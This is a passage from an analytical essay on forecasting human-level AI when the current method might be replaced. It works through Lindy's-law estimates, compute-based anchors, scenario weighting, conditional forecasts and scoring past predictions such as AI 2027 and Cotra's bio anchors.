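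Genewein and colleagues describe another possible limit, which they credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, such as force and cause, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian writing, however large the collection, could reason its way to general relativity. They regard AI's new proofs as exploration within a framework that people built. Even if this hypothesis is true, a forecaster could expect large gains from AI that works only with existing concepts.

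### The case for small steps

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and extra compute at answer time is not enough for human-level AI. They think today's methods might still develop into it fairly smoothly as developers add components without replacing the core. They expect that some improvements in memory, continual learning and decision-making will be necessary, and many researchers are already working on these within the present paradigm. Problems such as invented facts have become less severe with each generation of models, though Genewein and colleagues can't tell whether that will continue.

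The history of efficiency gains supports this view. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that to many small changes. Similarly, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants cut the training time 15-fold through 21 changes to nearly every part of the process.

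Even the transformer looks less sudden on closer inspection. Researchers had added attention to recurrent networks for translation in 2014, three years before the transformer. In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that recurrent networks' errors also fell along a smooth curve as training data grew. The transformer let developers use far more compute and accelerated a trend that had already begun.

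The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. But they list explicit world models as a possible shift, and reliable internal world models as a way the present paradigm might evolve. If AMI's methods end up as one component of a large language model, LeCun and his critics could both claim to have been right.

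### Scott Alexander's estimate

In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, but argues that such AI need not be far away. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for forecasting when you know only how long something has lasted.

Suppose a forecaster looks at a method at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the method has lasted *t* years, it will last at least *s* more only if that share is *t*/(*t* + *s*) or less, so

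chance of lasting *s* more years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If a method has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is *t*/(*t* + *s*). It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least another *t* years and a 25% chance of lasting less than *t*/3 more. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander gives a 25% chance of something equally revolutionary within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years.

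The result depends heavily on the landmark. The table applies the formula to the later entries in Alexander's own list.

| Landmark and Alexander's date | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at answer time (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
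| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The gaps between these landmarks shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2, but recent landmarks are easier to remember, and few people would call training on human feedback as important as the transformer. The list leaves out backpropagation, the standard way of training multi-layer networks, which became widely known in 1986. Adding it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years.

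Treating landmarks as random events with a constant average rate gives a similar spread. The three landmarks in the 16 years since deep learning imply a 43% chance of another within three years, and the four in the 59 years since multi-layer networks imply 18%. Alexander's 25% falls between the two, so it is reasonable, but whether it looks low or high depends on the list of landmarks used.

Past accuracy can't settle whether the formula works. It would have given even odds of a new landmark by 1993 if applied in 1980, and by 2043 if applied in 2005. Alexander's next landmark came in 2010. For moments picked at random within any gap between landmarks, the formula is right exactly as often as it should be. It assumes only that the moment is random, so it contains no information about AI. People also tend to ask about a method when it is in the news, which isn't a random moment.

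Alexander uses the same rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* to estimate how long the trend in AI capabilities will last, and he admits a similar weakness. If trend durations follow a particular statistical distribution, the rule gives a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, but he says he doesn't know what that would mean for AI. He would rather forecasters understood the process behind a trend and used the rule only when they don't.

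His estimate also covers any advance as revolutionary as the transformer, while the skeptics say that human-level AI needs a particular kind. If the missing ability is continual learning, an architecture that handles long texts with less computation would not supply it. If only half of these advances were the right kind, a 25% chance would fall to about 13%. That is still too high to support the claim Alexander set out to refute, that the need for a new paradigm puts human-level AI safely in the distant future.

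He expects the true wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI may soon do some of the research. But ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that a company could increase its number of artificial researchers 20-fold within hours or weeks, though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

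### Whether a successor would resume the trend at once

Alexander goes further, arguing that a new paradigm would barely disturb the trend. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where language models stopped, "going at the same rate." If he is right, a forecaster could extend the current trend even if the current method fails.

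A successor to transformers or pretraining will probably start near the old level of performance, because companies switch only when a new method at least matches the one they have. The chips and data centers are also already in place. Computing power kept rising through several changes of device for similar reasons.

But a successor may not be ready when the old method stalls. After expert systems, the field waited decades for one. Alexander's own example of the air-speed record also counts against him, since the record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour.

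The rate at which a new method's error falls with compute is even less certain than its starting point. Suppose a new method's error is 10% higher than the transformer's in a small experiment, but falls as compute to the power −0.07, while the transformer's falls as compute to the power −0.05. The two methods become equal at about 117 times the compute of that experiment. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the new method's error by 15% and the transformer's by 11%. After the switch, the best available error would fall faster but without a sudden drop, and a forecaster who assumed the old rate would underestimate progress. A new method whose error fell more slowly could be preferred for a while because it was cheaper, and the same forecaster would then overestimate progress.

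A company that compared the two methods at less than 117 times the scale of the small experiment would choose the wrong one. Genewein and colleagues warn that people may recognize a new paradigm only "at sufficient scale." Reaching that scale takes money and engineering, and the available software and chips may have been designed for the old method. Small tests can also wrongly favor the new method. MiniMax tried a form of attention that needs less computation, and it looked good until the models were large.

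Genewein and colleagues therefore call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody can know how much energy, compute and data the new method will need. That seems right for the rate at which AI capabilities improve, but some inputs don't depend on the method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending about 2.5 times, which together multiply compute by about 3.75 a year. If both trends continued, a successor that runs on the same kind of chips would have about 740 times as much compute after five years. Only their third factor, the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, comes from research on particular methods, and that progress might have to start over.

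### From invention to wide use

Alexander acknowledges that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but replies that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. The published compute figures suggest instead that enough computers already existed, and that it took three years for anyone to become confident enough to use that many on a transformer. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, over 10,000 times as many as the larger of the two original transformers took in 2017 (about 2 × 10¹⁹). But DeepMind had already used about as much compute as GPT-3 on its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Companies are now much more willing to bet that much compute on a new method, which should shorten the delay, but they would still need evidence that a particular method deserved it.

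The table gives the lag for several methods, counted in calendar years. The dates of wide use are partly a matter of judgment.

| Method | Published | Wide use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for images | 1989 | 2012, after the ImageNet contest | 23 |
| Long short-term memory, a recurrent network | 1997 | 2015, Google's speech recognition | 18 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016, Google Translate | 2 |
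| Transformer | 2017 | 2019, Google Search; 2022, ChatGPT | 2 to 5 |
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 |
| Reasoning in written steps | 2022 | 2024, o1-preview | 2 |
| Mamba layers | 2023 | 2025, hybrid models from NVIDIA and IBM | 2 |

The two oldest methods, like neural networks in general, had to wait for data and graphics chips, although LeCun's convolutional networks were already reading bank checks in the 1990s. Every method in the table published since 2014 took five years or less to spread. The table includes only methods that succeeded, so it shows how long a successful idea takes to spread, not how likely an idea is to succeed.

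Adding two to five years to Alexander's three-year estimate moves the 25% chance from about 2029 to between 2031 and 2034. This assumes nobody has invented the successor yet, but it may already exist without being recognized. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and Mamba appeared in 2023. A forecaster in early 2018 would probably not have listed "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 translation paper that introduced the transformer, as a landmark.

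## How to forecast AI while allowing for a change of method

A forecaster who can't name the successor to transformers or pretraining can still allow for one. The procedure has four steps: choose a quantity, state the conditions, weight several scenarios, and decide in advance which observations would change the weights.

### Choosing the quantity

The earlier cases favor tracking what AI can do over tracking the results of one training method. But extending a trend in what AI can do still requires past data, and for many tasks there is hardly any because AI's scores are still near zero.

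In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating from current performance works for tasks AI already does with at least minimal competence, but fails for tasks it does very badly or not at all. Erdil also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet, so a forecaster who only extends trends will greatly underestimate that value.

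His evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of present AI. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the pace they described, human-level AI would be a century or more away. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Later in the decade other economists called AI systems "prediction machines" because the leading method at the time learned to predict labels from examples. In 2016 the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

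Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of AI's effect on the economy over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of tasks are exposed to language models and that 23% of those are worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8% for the whole economy. Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better language models, but expects AI to do many more kinds of tasks within ten years. If 60% of tasks were exposed and 80% of those were worth automating, the same formula would give about 8%.

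Erdil chose these examples because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. They do show a common mistake, which is to treat the current method's weaknesses as weaknesses of AI in general.

The alternative is to compare the computation used to train AI with the computation the human brain performs. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a human-level system, given the right algorithm. The largest AI training runs passed that figure in about 2023, so he concludes that the right algorithm is still missing.

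Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimates that AI developers have already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in their own search, and he assumes that it is equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude from there up to 10⁴⁵. If they have used 10³⁰, 15 orders of magnitude remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 and give a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

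This estimate doesn't assume transformers, so it would still apply if another method replaced them. But it depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation would give 50%, and nobody knows how much of evolution's computation was necessary.

We can now partly check an older forecast of this kind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used several biological reference points to estimate the compute that human-level AI would need, then worked out when developers could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but that algorithms became about 200% more efficient each year instead of the 30% or so she expected. Effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year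 instead of 3.6-fold. A trillion-fold gain would take 22 years at her rate and 12 years at the actual one.

Cotra took the figure for algorithms mostly from one study of an image-recognition task. The task had become easy, so researchers had already made the improvements that took little effort. She warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the model for using single values where it needed ranges.

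A forecaster can extend trends where AI already has middling scores and reason from compute where its scores are near zero. The choice of measure still matters when extending trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, no longer relies only on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will keep getting steeper.

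They now prefer to track uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help. An uplift of 1.25 would therefore reach 5 after the extra 0.25 doubled four times. The measure's weakness is that it relies largely on engineers' own reports. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

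### Stating the conditions

Most AI forecasts hold only if investors keep paying, chip makers keep delivering, and no government or company deliberately slows the work. The fusion planners of 1976 gave a separate date for each level of funding, and AI forecasters can do the same.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on funding. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, when combined, multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, so a thousandfold gain would take 2.9 years. If spending stayed at its present level, the yearly factor would fall to 4.5 and the same gain would take 4.6 years, a delay of more than a year and a half even if no method stalled.

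To turn a conditional forecast into an overall probability, a forecaster also needs the chance that the conditions hold and the chance of the outcome if they don't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching some target by 2030 if the conditions hold, a 10% chance if they don't, and an 80% chance that they hold. The overall chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. People often quote the 60% without mentioning the conditions.

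The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same delay twice. If investors leave because progress has stalled, the resulting delay can count as a broken condition or as part of a stall scenario. Counting it as both makes the predicted date too late.

### Weighting the scenarios

The numbers in the following example are invented. The target is six doublings away on the forecaster's chosen measure, and each doubling takes four months.

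| Scenario | Weight | Months to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| The trend holds | 50% | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Progress stalls after two doublings, resumes 18 months later at the old rate | 30% | 8 + 18 + 16 = 42 |
| After two doublings, a faster method arrives that doubles every two months | 20% | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival by month 16, a 70% chance by month 24, and a 30% chance of waiting until month 42. These probabilities are more useful than the weighted mean of about 28 months (0.5 × 24 + 0.3 × 42 + 0.2 × 16), because none of the scenarios has arrival at 28 months.

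The six doublings take 24 months, and a stall adds the length of the pause. If the gap were zero, the stall scenario would take 8 + 0 + 16 = 24 months, the same as if the trend had held. It doesn't matter when the stall begins, as long as it comes before the target is reached and the old rate resumes afterwards. People who argue about whether the present method will stall are therefore often disagreeing about how long the field would take to recover.

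The next table keeps the weights and changes only the gap.

| Length of gap | Arrival in the stall scenario | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| 18 months | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 12 years | 58 months |
| 20 years | 22 years | 94 months |

Scott Alexander expects a gap of a few months if scaling stops working. The gap between the decline of expert systems and the success of deep networks was roughly twenty years. The median is 24 months in every row because 70% of the weight is on scenarios that have arrived by then. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same median even if one of them gives a 30% chance to a wait of 22 years.

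Changing the scenario weights has a smaller effect when the gap is short. With an 18-month gap, moving 20 percentage points from the trend to the stall raises the mean from 28 months to 31. The growth rate after the gap matters about as much as the gap's length. If the successor doubled every six months instead of every four, the stall scenario would take 50 months.

The scenario with the faster method needs a reason too, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one in his criticism of Cotra's forecast. He argued that if the present method were going to take until the 2050s to reach human-level AI, researchers would probably find a better one before then. If the present method has a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI by some date and an unrelated method has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. The two methods would compete for the same researchers and chips,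 so the second would probably add less than 10 points. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky was right about the dates, but no new paradigm has been needed so far, since reasoning models were too small a change to count.

The weights are still a matter of judgment. The *t*/(*t* + *s*) rule can help estimate how soon a comparable advance might appear, but not how long a gap would last.

### Deciding what would change the weights

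In the example, all three scenarios have produced two doublings by month eight, so measurements up to then can't distinguish them. By month 12, the total is three doublings if the trend holds, two if progress has stalled and four if the faster method has arrived.

Suppose the forecaster writes down that month-12 test in advance, and the measurement is about two doublings. Because measurements are noisy, the forecaster must also have estimated how likely that reading is in each scenario, say 15% if the trend holds, 70% in a stall and 5% with the faster method. Multiplying each figure by its original weight gives 7.5%, 21% and 1%. Rescaling these to total 100% gives new weights of about 25%, 71% and 3%, which move the mean from 28 months to about 37.

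Writing down the test first prevents the forecaster from explaining away the result. Useful tests for AI include whether prediction error keeps falling with compute as it has in the past, and whether larger training runs still improve results on unfamiliar tasks. For the second test, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They also suggest revising long forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research.

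They warn governments against treating such signs as automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. A forecaster has less at stake in each test, because the only response is to revise an estimate.

Anyone who wants to notice the next change of method needs to start measuring now, including on tasks that AI does badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a break in the trend of several records and found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a test built around unusual machine-learning problems, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

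The next step is to score the forecast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a good example. Greenblatt had taken seriously some arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. The doubling time in 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up somewhat but was about eight months behind the fast scenario. Because he had a number and a date in mind, he could say how far off the scenario was, and he adjusted his forecast accordingly.

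The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in a similar way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, so 100% means on schedule. The quantitative predictions came out at about 65%, which later data moved to about 75%. The result depended a good deal on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

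Probabilities need a different score, such as the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI's solution in September 2026 settled the question, so the 81% forecast scores 0.04 and the 30% forecast 0.49. One question proves little about a forecaster, but dozens that resolve within six to 24 months can show who is reliable.

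Scoring forecasts has already shown which forecasters learn from their mistakes. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on a mathematics test. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

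### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project often revises its forecasts, and its revisions since 2025 show that a forecast date can move far without any change of method.

| Date of forecast | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, with the authors' median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
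| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moves his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) in November 2025 to correct readers who had taken the scenario's year for a firm prediction. The December delay came from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of that delay. These milestones aren't identical, so the table shows the direction of each revision better than its exact size.

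Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached when a company would rather keep its AI and fire its researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

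Their main evidence is METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of which METR attributed to AI. From it they calculate that AI by itself is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They then apply several methods and get similar dates:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the uplift that engineers report gives mid-2028.
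- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold figure gives a median of February 2027.

Agreement between these four methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because they all extend the recent acceleration or start from it. None has a separate scenario for a stall. The probability the forecasters give to later dates has to cover a stall along with every other cause of delay, so a reader can't tell how long they would expect a stall to last.

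Their previous forecast shows why the ranges should probably be wider. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as 1.7-fold by November. The unlikely event may have happened, or METR's estimate may be too high. But after a miss that large within three months, a forecast for the next two years should allow for large errors in both directions.

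Expert surveys leave it almost entirely to respondents to decide how to account for a possible new method. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Some respondents presumably expected today's methods to be enough and others thought a new one would be needed, but the median combines their answers. The 13-year change could mean that researchers thought a new method was less likely to be needed, or that they expected it to be found sooner.

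The wording of the question changes the answer even more. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that this is 69 years later than the date for a closely related milestone, and that the median for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier.

Their RAND report, which reviews the main ways of forecasting human-level AI, puts the question of a new method at the center. They say plainly that extending a trend cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and they call the question of whether scaling will be enough arguably the central disagreement in the field. They sort the experts into groups and give the date each view implies:

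| View | Implied date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Scaling today's methods is enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Deep learning needs targeted new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |

Another group expects capable AI fairly soon but thinks the economy will absorb it slowly. A change of method would affect that group's forecasts much less.

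If the differences between these dates come mostly from waiting for a new method, they imply gaps of roughly ten and twenty years or more. Those gaps are in the bottom rows of the gap table and are much longer than Alexander's few months. Sarma and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three views, and they advise planners to prepare for several futures rather than rely on one date. They largely assume that the present pace of investment and improvement will continue, but they list things that could interrupt it, including a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit and a public backlash. They don't work out the case in which progress stagnates, and refer readers to Farmer and Lafond for it.

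### Whether past cases can supply the weights

One objection is that nobody has a sound basis for the 50%, 30% and 20%. Sarma and colleagues say that human-level AI has no precedent, which limits the value of historical analogies. AI already does some AI research, whereas transistors never helped to invent their successor. The past cases (tubes, oil, chips, expert systems and fusion) are also few, and people remember several of them because the forecasts failed. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the share that stalled as a probability.

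The objection is right about that, but refusing to choose weights doesn't avoid the problem. A forecast that extends the current trend and mentions no alternative gives the trend a weight of 100%, which the historical record supports no better than it supports 50%.

The cases are more useful for estimating the gap than for setting the weights. Computing and DNA sequencing kept improving because the successor was already on sale, while expert systems stalled with nothing comparable available. A forecaster can also check whether possible successors to current AI methods are already in use. Hybrid models are in commercial use, so a change of architecture would probably cause a short gap or none. World models and continual learning are mostly still in the laboratory, so the gap could be much longer if progress came to depend on them. These estimates are judgments based on a handful of cases.

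Sometimes the exact weights don't matter. If the gap is 18 months and the chance of a faster method is fixed at 20%, raising the weight on a stall from 10% to 50% moves the mean only from 24 months to 31. A company that would make the same plans for either date doesn't need to settle the weight. With a ten-year gap, the same change moves the mean from 34 months to 82, so the weight is worth debating.

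A forecast's weak foundations are not a reason to expect nothing unusual, though critics sometimes treat them as one. Astral Codex Ten points out that Cotra's critics could correctly say that her model was uncertain, but the error that mattered made her dates too late.

Forecasters who score well on questions about next year may do badly on questions about the next decade, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record on human-level AI because it hasn't arrived. Short-term questions can still reveal a change of method early, as ARC-AGI-1 scores did within months of the first reasoning models. But they can't show in advance how long a stall would last, so forecasters would have to keep revising their estimate of its length during the stall.
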